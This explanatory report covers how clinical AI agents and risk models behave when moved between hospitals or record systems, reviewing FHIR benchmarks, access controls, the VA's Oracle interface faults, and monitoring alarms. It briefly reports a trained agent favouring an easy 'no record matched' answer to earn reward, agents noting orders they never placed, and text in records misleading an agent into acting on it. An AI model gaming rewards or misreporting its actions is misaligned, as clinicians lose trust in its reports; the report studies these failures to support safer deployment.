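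Training raised the model's score on 424 held-out questions from 19.7% to 76.7%. On the same questions, o4-mini scored 46.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 51.9%, and GLM-5, a far larger open model, 58.7%. The training compares eight attempts at each question, so a question on which all eight succeed or all eight fail provides nothing to compare. Leaving out such questions raised the final score from about 63% to 77%.

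The model first learned to answer that no record matched, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. It later improved on the other questions but still followed medication references inconsistently.

The researchers credit the gain to the model learning the conventions of one server, which helps at that hospital but is a weakness at others. For example, the trained agent finds laboratory results by matching the test's display name, which another laboratory may word differently. The researchers didn't test the model on a second hospital's data, so nobody knows how much of the 57-point gain would carry over.

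Another approach stores what the agent learns outside the model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, point out that hospitals differ in their FHIR addresses, drug lists and procedures, so what a model learns in training can fail at a new hospital. Their system writes short rules from practice runs in a simulator, then looks up a relevant rule at each step. It raised one open model's success rate on MedAgentBench, described below, by almost 23 percentage points. A hospital could replace the rules without retraining the model, although Yang and colleagues have not yet tried this at several sites. Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *FHIR-AgentEval*, also found that a memory of earlier runs improved performance by 9.1% on new appointment and genetic-testing tasks.

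### Placing orders

*MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 tasks written by clinicians, set in the records of 100 Stanford patients. Some tasks ask the agent to look up a value, while others require it to act, for example by checking a patient's potassium level and ordering replacement potassium if it is low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 12 models tested at the benchmark's release in January 2025, completing 69.67% of the tasks.

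*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised agent using GPT-4.1 later reached 91%. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the revision refined the instructions, added tools for arithmetic and formatting, and gave the agent a memory that gains a new instruction after each failure. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4.1, which was newer than the original models, and some from instructions that apply only to this benchmark.

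MedAgentBench doesn't carry out orders, so neither score shows that an order would have reached a record system. The benchmark checks only that the request is readable, then reports success to the agent. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one order to the benchmark's own server at two addresses. The server created the order at /fhir/ServiceRequest and rejected it at /fhir/, but an agent in the benchmark gets the same success message for both. An agent can therefore score well without having to recover from a rejected order.

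The scoring can also miss unsafe shortcuts. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check that should come before the order. The benchmark's original scoring program passed all 38.

#### The same task, run five times

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each, with identical inputs, on two small open models. With one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, set to allow some randomness, the agent placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and the orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 the orders differed in clinical content, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose.

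In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave the same verdict every time, nearly always a fail, so the score didn't reflect the variation. The models were small and compressed, and larger ones may be more consistent, but PhysicianBench shows that a much stronger model was also inconsistent.

### Completing a whole piece of work

PhysicianBench comes closest to a doctor's work. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, and take an average of 27 tool calls each. An agent might have to review a patient's history, judge whether a treatment is adequate, order tests and write a plan. Each task has its own FHIR R4 server with the patient's record. The agent places its orders on this server, and a program then checks that they exist and have the right drug, dose and frequency.

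In May 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, and 28% of them on every one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, with 31.7% and 18%. GPT-5.5 is still first on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard, which does not seem to include the stronger models released since.

On average across the 12 models, half of the failed checks involved clinical reasoning, 19% involved orders and 12% involved finding data. A better data standard would have done little to prevent the clinical reasoning failures.

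The agent's most common failure with orders was to write the right action in its note but never create the order. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 put an urgent cardiology referral in the plan of a patient with adrenal insufficiency but did not create the referral. A doctor who read the plan could easily assume somebody had sent it. A simple check in ordinary code can catch this mistake by comparing the note with the orders on the server before anyone signs.

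### Telling the agent how the records work

*PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Oracle Health, reports the newest results. It tests agents on synthetic patients with questions such as whether a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit. The agent must decide whether the record supports the claim, refutes it, contains conflicting evidence or has too little to tell. To pass, it must also cite exactly the right records and show a complete search where the question needs one.

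In one experiment, adding only a hint that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished" raised GPT-5.6 Terra's pass rate from 36% to 80% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 38% to 49%. The hint made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or an open Qwen model. The Qwen model was already finding the right visit almost every time and failing for other reasons.

In the main study, when the record held too little evidence, Luna correctly reported this in 49% of cases without the hint but only 29% with it. Without the hint, Luna had often failed to find the visit, so it gave the right answer without seeing the relevant records. Once it found them, it often misread them. A hospital that checks only an agent's answers would count those accidentally correct answers as successes.

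The agents performed much better with fuller instructions. On edited records from 74 MIMIC-IV patients, adding complete rules for interpreting each status raised Luna's pass rate from 63% to 97% and Terra's from 62% to 99%. The rules were the benchmark's own, so the instructions partly revealed the grading criteria. Still, a hospital could use its mapping table to write similar instructions, listing its local codes, its status rules and the data missing from its interface.

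Those instructions need to be complete. In another experiment, a note listed the statuses that make an Observation usable but left out the rules for cancelled and conflicting results. In 32 cases with too little evidence, Luna wrongly labeled the claim as supported 15 times with this note and 3 times with an irrelevant note.

### What the scores show about moving an agent

| Benchmark | Best score | Model and date | Patient data | What happens to orders |
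|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR-AgentBench | 50% | o4-mini, 2025 | One Boston hospital, with local codes | Reading only |
| FHIR-AgentBench, 424 questions | 77% | Qwen3-8B after training, 2026 | The same | Reading only |
| MedAgentBench | 70% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025 | Stanford | Not carried out |
| MedAgentBench, revised agent | 91% | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Stanford | Not carried out |
| PhysicianBench | 46% | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Stanford, in standard codes | Carried out on a test server |
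| PatientFlowSynth, with the hint | 80% | GPT-5.6 Terra, November 2026 | Synthetic | Reading only |

Current models would probably do better on most of these tests. But higher scores would still be weak evidence that an agent can work across different hospitals, because each benchmark uses one set of conventions. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench both use Stanford patient data on open-source HAPI FHIR servers, so doing well on both shows only that an agent can handle that combination.

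Liu and colleagues also translated the patients' data into standard codes such as LOINC before the test, which removed one of the main difficulties of moving an agent between hospitals. FHIR-AgentBench keeps the source hospital's codes, and its agents had trouble with them.

Test servers also have fewer restrictions and delays than a vendor's live interface, which may reject some requests, limit how many an agent can send, or respond slowly at busy times. Lee and colleagues left out questions about several patients at once partly because such delays would have dominated the results. Doctors do ask such questions, for example which patients on a ward have rising creatinine.

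Hospital B therefore needs to run its own test on its own interface. It could start with a few hundred questions that staff have already worked through, including some whose answer is not in the record. The agent should attempt each one several times, and the testers should check its searches as well as its answers.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way for language models to find and use outside tools. An MCP server lists its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent picks a tool and sends the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

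MCP works on top of FHIR and does not replace it. Suppose Hospital B's MCP server has a tool for finding laboratory results. When the agent requests patient 8213's creatinine, the MCP server turns the request into a FHIR search and adds the access token, which the model never has to receive. It then sends the search to the FHIR server and returns the results to the agent.

Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs*, built an open-source system that fetches a patient's conditions, drugs, observations and procedures from a FHIR server and uses a language model to summarise them for a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. To connect it to another FHIR server, a programmer changes the address and credentials in a settings file. The researchers demonstrated it on synthetic patients from a public test server, whose records don't have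 the gaps and local codes found in a live hospital's data.

MCP makes the connection easier to move but does not change the data, including any local codes. It also does not by itself determine which tools a hospital offers or what they return. For example, one hospital's tool for laboratory results might include preliminary values that another's omits.

An MCP server is still a good place to prevent the mistakes in the ibuprofen example. Programmers can write ordinary code there that reads every page, follows medication references, removes results marked entered-in-error and reports when the FHIR server refuses a request. The model then doesn't have to handle these steps itself.

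HL7 and the US government both want to combine MCP with FHIR. In November 2025, Vreeman wrote on HL7's blog that agents will need specifications of what AI tools are, what they can do, and what inputs and outputs to expect. Vreeman expected HL7 to explore how to adapt MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, for use with FHIR. ONC expressed a similar hope in its HTI-5 rule. Neither statement requires vendors to offer an MCP server or specifies what an agent may do through one.

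### Limiting what an agent may do

A hospital can instruct an agent never to place an order, but the agent may not always comply. If the agent's access token doesn't allow it to create orders, the server will reject any order it tries to place.

Permissions matter even more because text in a record can mislead an agent. A record contains letters, messages and scanned documents from many people, and a language model takes in this text in the same way as its instructions, so it may act on a sentence that was only part of the data. Somebody could plant such a sentence, or it could be an innocent line in an old letter that asks the reader to stop a drug. A hospital should assume that this will happen at some point and set permissions accordingly.

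| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Any change to the record | Staff have to enter orders and notes themselves |
| Narrow scopes | Access to other patients or unneeded data | The agent may lack something relevant |
| Drafts that a clinician signs | Orders that nobody has reviewed | Clinicians' time and attention |
| Audit logs | Errors that nobody can trace | Storage, protection and staff to read them |
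| Limits on volume | Hundreds of errors in an hour | Legitimate work stops at busy times |

Read-only access is a sensible starting point, and the certified interface already supports it. A read-only agent can still cause harm, since a doctor may act on a summary that leaves out a drug.

A SMART token carries permissions called scopes, and narrow scopes can confine the agent to the patient whose chart is open. This guards against the agent opening another patient's record by mistake, but rules out questions about a whole ward. The agent also needs to report any data it could not read.

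An agent can prepare an order as a draft and leave the decision to a clinician. FHIR has a "draft" status for this, but another tool that ignores the status could count the draft as an active order. The bigger problem is review time. If an agent drafts 200 orders a day and each takes 45 seconds to review, clinicians will spend two and a half hours a day reviewing them. Clinicians may also stop checking carefully if only four of the 200 are wrong.

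The information shown to the clinician matters as much as the signature. Ghafouri planted errors in agents' runs, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check, and asked six language models to find them. The table covers errors that didn't change the agent's final answer. The middle column shows how much more often the models flagged a faulty run than the correct version of the same run.

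| What the checking model saw | Extra flags on faulty runs | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 46 points | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 81 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

Language models checking an agent's work were guessing when they saw only its final answer. Adding the agent's reasoning barely helped, and it made them worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value. These figures may not apply to doctors, but a doctor who sees only "potassium replacement ordered" also can't know whether the agent looked up the potassium level. The draft order should show that result and its time, copied directly from the record. Language models combined with a rule-based checker that could see the full record caught 97% of the planted errors, so an automatic check before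 the clinician's review is probably worth having.

Audit logs should record every request, how many pages of the reply the agent read, and the versions of the model and its instructions. If an agent misses a rise in creatinine because it read only 10 of 14 results, staff can then find the cause in the log. The log contains patient data, so it needs the same protection as the patient record. Somebody also has to read the log for it to prevent errors.

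**Limits on volume** contain the damage when the other safeguards fail. A hospital might cap the agent at 20 drafts an hour and stop it after repeated failures. PhysicianBench's software, for example, ends a run when the same tool returns the same error five times in a row. But a limit that is too low will stop the agent on a busy night, when staff need it most.

### One fault at many hospitals

A shared interface could also let one faulty agent repeat an error at many hospitals. This risk is inferred from how software spreads, not from a specific incident. When programmers had to write a custom interface for each hospital, moving a tool between hospitals was slow, but a mistake in one interface affected only that hospital. With FHIR, a company can run the same agent at 200 hospitals and update it at all of them in one night.

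Suppose an update makes an agent used by 200 hospitals mistake some drug orders for doses that nurses gave. If each hospital asks it 20 questions a day about drugs, and the fault makes 1% of the answers wrong, the agent will give 40 wrong answers a day. Each hospital will see only about one every five days, and its staff could easily dismiss that as an isolated error.

The shared interface also lets one correction reach every hospital as fast as the fault did. Some faults won't spread everywhere, since an agent that mishandles local laboratory codes will fail only at hospitals that use them. The faults most likely to spread are in the parts that FHIR standardizes, such as statuses and references, and in the language model itself. Agents from different companies may share a fault if they use the same model.

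A hospital can protect itself by requiring notice of each update and rerunning its test questions before accepting the new version. Companies can release an update to a few hospitals first. Hospitals may still need to pool their results to find rare errors. According to Vreeman, some academic medical centres now run more than 200 AI models, and health systems that work with HL7 have begun to discuss open standards for sharing data on how the models perform.

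## When the record system is upgraded or replaced

A new record system, or a new version of its interface, can change the codes and fields an AI tool depends on. A tool that passed every test at a hospital can therefore fail a year later, even if its code, the patients and the doctors are the same. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from a Boston hospital that changed its intensive-care record system in 2008.

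### The 2008 change in Boston

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center replaced its CareVue system with MetaVision, which had its own number for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

Many researchers use this hospital's data, but the public version hides the real dates to protect patients' privacy, which made it hard to test a model on later years. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the year of each admission under a special agreement. They trained models on past years and tested them on later ones, as a hospital would.

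The study covered 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. The models used 181 laboratory results and vital signs from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. In the *raw* version of the data, each item number was a separate input, so heart rate had two inputs, item 211 from one record system and item 220045 from the other. In the *grouped* version, experts sorted the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them, so heart rate became a single input.

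The table shows results for models retrained every year on all earlier data. The largest drop is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
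| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The random forest had learned how heart rates in item 211 relate to the risk of death. After the switch, item 211 was empty, so the patients looked as if nobody had measured their heart rates. The values were now in item 220045, but that input had been empty in all the training data, so the model had learned nothing about it. The forest could still return a probability for every patient, and its output would not have revealed the fault.

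Even with yearly retraining, most of the models using raw data recovered slowly, and GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of new data. One likely reason is that the old system's records still made up most of the training set. A hospital that relies on routine retraining to repair a tool could therefore run a poor model for years, even though correcting the mapping might take a day.

The usual way of testing models, which mixes all the years at random, would also have hidden the problem. When Nestor and colleagues tested the random forest this way on raw data, it scored 0.82, but it averaged 0.76 when tested on later years. With grouped data the two figures were almost the same, 0.86 and 0.85.

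### What a shared code would have changed

For heart rate, a LOINC code does the same job as the experts' grouping. If both systems had sent heart rates through FHIR with the LOINC code 8867-4, a tool could have used the same query before and after the switch.

But someone has to attach the LOINC code to the new system's item. The respiratory rate that an agent missed in FHIR-AgentBench came from this same hospital and was coded with a MetaVision item number.

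The experts also combined glucose readings from finger-prick tests, serum and whole blood into one input, whereas LOINC has separate codes for different specimens. If a new record system comes with new bedside meters, a tool that searches for one glucose code could lose most of its readings even though every result is coded correctly.

Even with grouping, the LSTM still dropped by as much as 0.13. Patients, treatments and charting habits also change, sometimes abruptly. In 2004, with no change of system, staff began recording one type of blood pressure reading much more often.

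The improvement from 0.29 to 0.06 came from groups that experts built by hand for this one database, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adopting FHIR. Nestor and colleagues say that another record system would need new groups. They studied one hospital, models that are now old, and only two predictions. The other prediction was whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days, and there the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw data and 0.03 with grouped data. Still, the study shows that a model can lose most of its value when its inputs change names, and that keeping the meaning of each input constant prevents much of the loss.

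### Decline while the record system stays the same

Models can also get worse without a new record system. The news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT built copies of two commercial sepsis models, one from Epic and one from Dascena, using the types of input each company had published. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues trained the copies on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients at the same Boston hospital. The table gives the AUROCs of the neural-network versions.

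| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's, more than 40 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's, six vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

Most of the decade's decline in the first row came in one step in October 2015, when the hospital moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next version of the standard list of diagnosis codes. The model had been trained only on the old codes, so it could no longer detect when a patient had diabetes or kidney disease. Both versions are shared standards, so a tool that follows a standard correctly can still break when the standard changes.

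The diagnosis codes had contributed almost nothing to the network's performance. When the researchers mixed data from all the years, it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. A developer who drops inputs that add so little has fewer that can break when the record system changes.

The codes don't explain the whole decline, because a simpler logistic regression model lost about 0.08 with or without them. Doctors had also begun taking fewer culture samples early in a patient's stay. Since the research definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order cultures, the average recorded start of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. Yang and colleagues note that they did not measure the commercial products directly or retrain the copies as a hospital might.

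Results from two German hospitals were more reassuring. Rezk (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained separate models at each hospital to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, then tested them on data from up to four later years, including the pandemic. None of the AUROCs changed significantly.

But at one of the hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Rezk thinks this probably happened because patients' records contained more observations each year. Nurses there would have had about 45% more patients with alerts for the same number of sepsis cases, and a hospital that tracked only AUROC would not have noticed. Alert rates at the other hospital stayed level, so each hospital has to monitor its own alert rate.

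Neither hospital's results provide much evidence about replacing a record system, which the study was not designed to test. The researchers also assessed the models at the end of each stay, when the record is fullest, so the AUROCs of 0.90 and above are higher than clinicians should expect on a ward.

Newer models that are trained on whole patient records and then adapted to one prediction may handle gradual change better. They have often ranked patients in later years more accurately than simple models, although their probabilities have sometimes become less accurate. They still need codes that appeared in their training data, or a mapping to those codes, so they offer no obvious protection against a switch from item 211 to item 220045.

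### Wrong drug identifiers at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is replacing its own record system, VistA, with Oracle Health's, a few hospitals at a time. Patients can use any VA hospital, so the old and new systems have to exchange data until the last hospital has switched.

When a doctor prescribes a drug in the new system, the system sends the prescription to a central database with a number that identifies the drug. When a doctor at a hospital still on VistA orders something, the software there looks up those numbers to check the order against the patient's other drugs and allergies. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2024) reports that a coding error by Oracle Health gave some prescriptions another drug's number when VA's mail-order pharmacy processed them together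 with at least one other prescription. Patients received the right drugs, but hospitals on VistA checked new orders against the wrong ones.

This was conventional decision support, which applies fixed rules about drug interactions and allergies rather than machine learning. But an AI tool that read the same database would have received the same wrong drug entries.

The fault began with the first hospital's move in October 2020, and VA did not discover it until 31 March 2023. That day a clinician at a VistA hospital received a warning about an interaction between two drugs that do not interact. Within hours, staff traced the problem to the interface, which was giving different drugs the same number. Oracle Health corrected the interface a week later.

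The correction did not repair the data already in the database for about 120,000 patients. About 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at VistA hospitals, and VA did not know whether any had been harmed. While investigating the first fault, staff found others, including missing prescriptions, discontinued drugs listed as active, and allergy warnings that did not appear. VA could not tell which patients these affected, so it counted everyone with a drug or an allergy recorded at a hospital on the new system as at risk. That group numbered about 250,000 by September 2023.

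One patient needed daily prednisone because a brain injury had left the body unable to make enough cortisol. When the patient entered a treatment programme at a VistA site, the latest prednisone prescription was missing from the data staff saw, so nobody ordered the drug. During admission, the software also showed a false interaction warning, which the nurse practitioner overrode. On the fifth day the patient felt faint, became confused and angry, and found the prescription on a mobile phone. An emergency department then supplied the prednisone.

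VA had planned tests of the interface before it went live. According to a VA official, these tests focused on sending the data to the central database and did not check whether the data were accurate when VistA hospitals used them. The HL7 messages that carried the data could be valid even when they identified the wrong drug.

#### VA's response and the rollout today

VA told clinicians at VistA hospitals to check drug interactions by hand for patients who had used the new system. The inspector general judged these checks too complex and time-consuming to sustain. VA also dropped its request for Oracle Health to resend corrected data and chose to let the affected prescriptions expire instead. It planned to mark the last of them inactive in August 2024.

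VA accepted all nine recommendations from its Office of Inspector General, which now lists them all as implemented, the last in August 2025.

VA has resumed the rollout of its new record system after a pause of about three years. According to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published on 18 November 2026, VA moved 13 medical centres to the new system in six months of 2026, having moved six between 2020 and 2024. It plans to move 26 more in 2027. VA officials told GAO that the first four centres to move in 2026, all in Michigan, are generally meeting their performance targets, though a survey of users is not yet complete. VA has not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

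An association of VA doctors and dentists wants another pause in the rollout of the new record system, with independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). So far 19 sites have moved. VA plans about 170 deployments by 2031 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled*) and is seeking to extend Oracle's contract to that year (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*). The old and new systems will probably keep exchanging drug data for another five years.

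### Research on other replacements

VA is an extreme case because of its size, and most of the evidence from elsewhere comes from single hospitals. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, by Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, reviewed 40 publications on replacements. A comparison of 17 hospitals found no link between replacing the record system and patients' deaths or readmissions within 30 days, so a replacement need not be dangerous overall.

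Several of the findings matter for decision support, though, because a new AI tool's alerts would have to compete with all the others for clinicians' attention. At one health system, drug-interaction alerts rose sixfold after the change. Staff then adjusted the rules and cut the alerts by 51%, which still left roughly three times as many as before the change. In two studies, clinicians accepted only 7.5% to 13% of alerts after the switch.

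When the Intermountain health system moved its hospitals to a new record system in stages, doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests immediately after the switch, and orders had not recovered by the end of the study. For the deterioration score, more patients would then lack a recent creatinine or lactate result, even if the data were mapped perfectly.

Hospitals also differ in how they move old data into the new system. Miake-Lye and colleagues cite a literature review with two case studies that found no two sites using the same method. Some hospitals retype records, some use scripts that imitate typing, and others translate free text into standard codes. A tool that compares today's creatinine with last year's therefore needs testing on migrated results as well as new ones.

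### What a new FHIR version can break

A hospital that keeps its vendor still receives new versions of the interface. In R5, for example, the status for completed hospital stays changes from "finished" to "completed". If Hospital B's vendor moved the interface to R5, the agent that looked for ibuprofen in patient 8213's last stay could send a query that worked the day before and wrongly conclude that the patient had no earlier stay.

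Changes that stop a tool at once are usually safer because somebody notices the failure. The table covers both new FHIR versions and complete replacements of the record system.

| Change | What happens to the tool | How soon staff notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor closes the address of the R4 server | Every request fails | Within minutes, if failed requests raise an alarm |
| The server no longer accepts the tool's form of SMART scopes | The tool gets no token, or one with fewer permissions | At once, unless some permissions remain |
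| A status such as "finished" gets a new name | Searches may return nothing | Perhaps never |
| The laboratory changes its LOINC code for creatinine | New results disappear, and the tool keeps using old ones | When the old results expire |
| The new record system gives every patient a new FHIR id | Stored ids match nobody, or somebody else | Possibly only after an error |

The last row needs particular care because patient 8213 will probably have a different id on the new server, and another patient could be given 8213. If the deterioration score stores yesterday's creatinine under that id, it could combine two people's results. Before the switch, the developers should link stored data to the hospital's own patient number and confirm each match with the date of birth.

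A new version of a profile can cause problems even if the FHIR release stays the same. For example, a tool written for an older version of US Core may look for a patient in a laboratory result that now describes a device.

R6 is not yet final, so US hospitals have time to prepare for it. Hospital B's contract should require notice of each change and a period in which the old and new versions run at separate addresses. The tool can also download the server's CapabilityStatement every night and compare it with a saved copy, which requires very few resources. This check would reveal a new FHIR release or a withdrawn search parameter even if staff had not yet read the vendor's notice, but it would not reveal a new laboratory code.

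### Preparing for the switch

#### List the tools and their inputs

If Hospital B decides to change vendors, it first needs a list of every tool that reads from or writes to the record system, including simple rules and scripts that a department set up years ago. For each tool, the list should name the person responsible, the inputs with their codes and units, the place where the output appears, and what staff would do without the tool. For the deterioration score, the mapping table already contains most of this.

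Hospitals can easily lose track of newer tools. The VA gave clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited its ability to monitor errors, according to an inspector general's report covered by FedScoop. If a tool is missing from the hospital's list of AI tools, it won't be in the test plan for the new record system.

#### Run the old and new feeds side by side

Comparing an AI tool's scores under the old and new FHIR versions is fairly easy, because both versions read the same records. The tool can send each query to both versions' addresses, and any difference in the resulting scores needs an explanation.

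A full replacement is harder to test because nurses chart in only one system at a time. The laboratory's software can send a copy of each result to both, but somebody has to enter heart rates in the new system for a set of test patients. If another hospital in the group has already switched, its live data are a better test. Hospital B might find the following for the same patients and hours:

| Check | Old system | New system | Cause |
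|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a heart rate | 98% | 0% | The new system sends a local code that isn't in the mapping |
| Patients with a creatinine from the past day | 90% | 90% | |
| Median creatinine, mg/dL | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Patients with a lactate from the past day | 30% | 18% | Two wards' analysers aren't connected yet |

The developers should compare the values at the point where the model reads them, since VA's tests stopped one step too early. They also need to test every route the data can take. If they check 300 prescriptions and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (by a common rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number checked), but only for prescriptions like those 300. VA's fault affected only prescriptions that the mail-order pharmacy processed together with others, so a sample of any size from a hospital's own pharmacy would have missed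 it.

#### Validate again

Once the inputs agree, Hospital B should repeat the local validation and the silent run. It can use the earlier results as a baseline, because its patients will be much the same in the month before the switch and the month after. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore points to the data or to new working habits. For instance, if doctors order fewer lactate tests while they learn the new system, the score may underestimate some patients' risk until they resume their usual testing.

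### Switching the tool off

People find it hard to turn off a tool in the middle of a busy switch, especially if they are not sure it is wrong. Hospital B should therefore decide the conditions beforehand and name someone on each shift who can act on them without calling a meeting. For the deterioration score, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of patients have no heart rate in one run | Hide all scores and call the IT staff |
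| A score appears under the wrong patient | Hide all scores until the developers find the cause |
| Weekly alerts differ from the baseline by more than a quarter | Review within a day, and hide the scores if nobody can explain the change |
| A nurse reports a score that makes no clinical sense | Check its inputs against the record the same day |

The last condition is the cheapest and perhaps the most valuable, since VA found its fault because a clinician questioned a warning.

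In an alert on 5 September, VA also told doctors and pharmacists to stop using the new system's dose-checking tool because "users cannot verify which content is correct", The Spokesman-Review reports. Rezk mentions a hospital that shut down its sepsis model during the pandemic after the alert rate more than doubled.

Switching off the automatic score is only safe if staff have a fallback. Nurses at Hospital B could calculate a simple early-warning score by hand from vital signs, as many hospitals already do. They need to practise this beforehand, and the screen has to show that the automatic score is off. The fallback must also be quick enough for staff to keep using it for as long as necessary. VA's manual drug checks might have worked for a weekend, but hospitals needed them for more than a year.

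### Which alarm would have caught the heart-rate change

Suppose Hospital B missed the heart-rate fault in testing. On the first morning with the new system, every search for heart rates succeeds but returns no results. The score's pipeline replaces the missing heart rates with 80, a typical value, and keeps running. The table shows how the usual alarms would respond.

| Alarm | Before | After | When it goes off |
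|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | None | None | Never |
| Missing heart rates | 2% | 100% | In the first run |
| Median heart rate, after filling gaps | 82 | 80 | Never |
| Spread of heart rates, after filling gaps | Most between 60 and 110 | All exactly 80 | In the first run |
| Alerts | 40 a day | 30 a day | After about a week |
| AUROC | 0.80 | Lower | After weeks or months |

The alarm for missing inputs is the best one here, and it would have worked just as well in Boston, where item 211 stopped arriving. A second alarm that counts codes missing from the mapping table would also be useful, because it would show thousands of readings under 220045, where the heart rates had gone. Both alarms have to use the data as they arrive, before the pipeline fills any gaps.

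A change in the alert rate takes time to detect because the rate varies from day to day. If the score normally raises 40 alerts a day, chance alone will produce about 28 to 52 on most days, so a day with 30 looks ordinary. A week at 30 a day gives 210 alerts, which is clearly below the normal weekly range of roughly 247 to 313. A change in AUROC takes even longer to detect, since the hospital has to wait until enough patients have deteriorated.

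None of these figures would have revealed VA's wrong drug numbers, because every prescription had a number and every number belonged to a real drug. A program could have found the fault by flagging any number that appeared with two different drug names. A pharmacist could also have found it by comparing the original prescriptions of 50 patients a month with what staff at a VistA hospital saw.

Detecting gradual changes requires a fixed baseline. The sepsis alert rate at the German hospital rose by about 0.15 percentage points a month, far too little to notice from one month to the next. Hospital B should compare each month with the period when it last validated the score, and change that baseline only after validating the score again.
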